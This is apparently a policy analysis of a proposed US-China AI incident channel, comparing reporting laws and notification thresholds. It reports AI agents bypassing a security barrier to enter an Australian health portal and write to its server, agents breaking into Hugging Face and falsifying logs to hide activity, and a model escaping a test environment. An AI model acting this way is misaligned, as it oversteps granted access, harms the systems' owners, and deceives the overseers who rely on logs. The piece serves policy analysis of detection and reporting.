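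It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no such comparison. The leaders' conversation may have served as the session, since both governments say the two leaders discussed AI.

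It is also unclear whether the channel is running yet. In the CCTV programme, broadcast in early October, Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was. Five weeks later, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Promises that need a company and promises that do not

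| Promise | Where it comes from | What it needs from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Nothing, since a government can order it |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September texts | Prompt reports of what went wrong |
| Comparing methods of testing models | Bessent's speech before Shenzhen | Some technical knowledge |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks | Unknown until the governments define them |

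A government can keep the military promise by giving orders to its own armed forces, even when a private lab supplies the model, but that does not make the promise strong. CCTV relays a CNN report that an AI system led the American military to mistake a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report. People took part at every stage, so boarding the ship would not have broken either version of the promise Bessent described.

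### How a warning would travel

Chris Lehane of OpenAI told CCTV that people had discussed a sort of "red telephone" for AI. The original, the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963, connected two governments that owned the missiles they were worried about. But the first person to know of an AI accident is likely to be an engineer at a private company or someone at the organisation the system has harmed.

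| Step | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A lab notices | Depends on the lab's own monitoring | Depends on the lab's own monitoring |
| The lab reports | 15 days under California law, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; no general federal rule | Four hours for most serious cybersecurity incidents, one hour for critical infrastructure |
| An agency judges severity | California's emergency office may inform federal officials, with no deadline | Provincial office has one hour to pass the gravest incidents to Beijing |
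| The other capital hears | No deadline | No deadline |

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but it defines the term narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophe, as well as stolen model weights or a loss of control if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

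No federal law specifically requires AI developers to report what their agents do to someone else's computers. Warner's bill, which Cruz blocked in September, would have required developers to report incidents. A 2022 law provides a 72-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but it puts the duty on the victim and depends on detailed rules that officials have repeatedly delayed.

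Even if an incident report reached Washington, someone would have to decide whether to tell Beijing. Bessent's Treasury negotiated the channel, but the government's main AI testing staff work at the Commerce Department. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend an arrangement in its own report.

China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are much faster on paper. A report could go from a company to the provincial office of the CAC, the internet regulator, and on to Beijing within five hours. But the rules apply to operators of networks in China, and they grade incidents largely by damage to Chinese systems, people and the economy. A lab whose agent quietly read files on a foreign server might conclude that it did not have to report the incident.

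### The Australian health portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was collecting Australian medical data when a security barrier blocked it. According to CCTV, the agent got around the barrier, entered a government health data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI discovered this during a review in August, emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September and apologised publicly on 28 September.

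If the intrusion happened on 15 June and OpenAI found it on 15 August, 61 days passed before the company knew about it, and another 26 before the Australian government did. More than two-thirds of the delay would then have come before any reporting duty could apply.

California law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because nobody was hurt and opening some files falls far short of a catastrophe. If it had, the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 30 August, 11 days before OpenAI's email.

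In CCTV's account, the company wrote to the Australian government directly and the US government played no part. That can work when the country is an ally and the company does business there. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, and it might hesitate to tell Chinese officials how its agent had broken into a government system. It would probably ask the US government first, and the warning would then depend on an official who had no fixed procedure to follow.

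### The attack on Hugging Face

The chain also failed at the first step in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A lab that relies on such logs to detect incidents may therefore miss the most worrying incidents.

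California's definition fits this case somewhat better because of the deception, though OpenAI could argue that the risk of catastrophe had not risen. Outsiders might never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, since California exempts these reports from its public records law.

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have known about the attack before Washington did. It could then have used the channel to ask whether an American lab was responsible. A government needs less from its domestic law to answer such a question than to volunteer a warning, because officials know what to look for and have only a few labs to call. But if events had followed the same dates as in July, OpenAI would not have known the answer for another four days. If Washington had denied American involvement on 17 July and corrected itself on the 20th, Chinese officials could have taken an honest mistake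 for a lie.

### A comparable incident at a Chinese lab

A Chinese AI agent that broke into an American hospital's records would test the chain at different points. If the lab noticed and told the CAC, officials could summon the lab's managers and inspect its files within a day. They could then decide not to tell Washington, and since the lab would not have to inform the public, American officials might never find out that Beijing had known.

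The nearest Chinese case so far provides little evidence either way, because no lab in China had to notice the incident. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, where British evaluators were running the model and could see the escape themselves.

Open-weight models make the first step even harder. If someone in a third country downloads K3 and builds an agent that attacks a hospital, Moonshot has no logs of the attack to report. Beijing could promise to help trace the model, but not to warn of the attack. Washington is in the same position with the models that Meta and Nvidia have published.

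Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government would be unlikely to report its own hackers' use of AI, and it might keep quiet about an accident that exposed a secret operation.

### Why reporting duties at home come first

Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two could agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff.

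The rules for nuclear accidents support his order of steps. Under a 1986 convention adopted after the Chernobyl disaster, governments must promptly notify any country that an accident could affect, even when a private company runs the plant. The United States can do this because federal rules require plant operators to tell the regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. It has no equivalent federal rule for incidents covered by the AI channel.

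Choosing the threshold would be harder than for a radiation leak. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold would give each side early notice of dangerous behaviour but would also require each to reveal more about its labs.

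Companies may also resist. A lab that reports an incident creates evidence that regulators and private plaintiffs can use against it, and an exact account of how an agent got past a security barrier could help others do the same. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The two sides could reduce the risk of imitation by sending a short warning immediately and the technical details after the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

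A deadline would also have limited effect unless labs watched their agents more closely. With the mid-month dates assumed for the Australian case, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning forward from 10 September to 18 August, still 64 days after the intrusion. To warn Beijing within a week of a similar incident, Washington would need a rule requiring labs to check every few days what their agents do on other people's computers.
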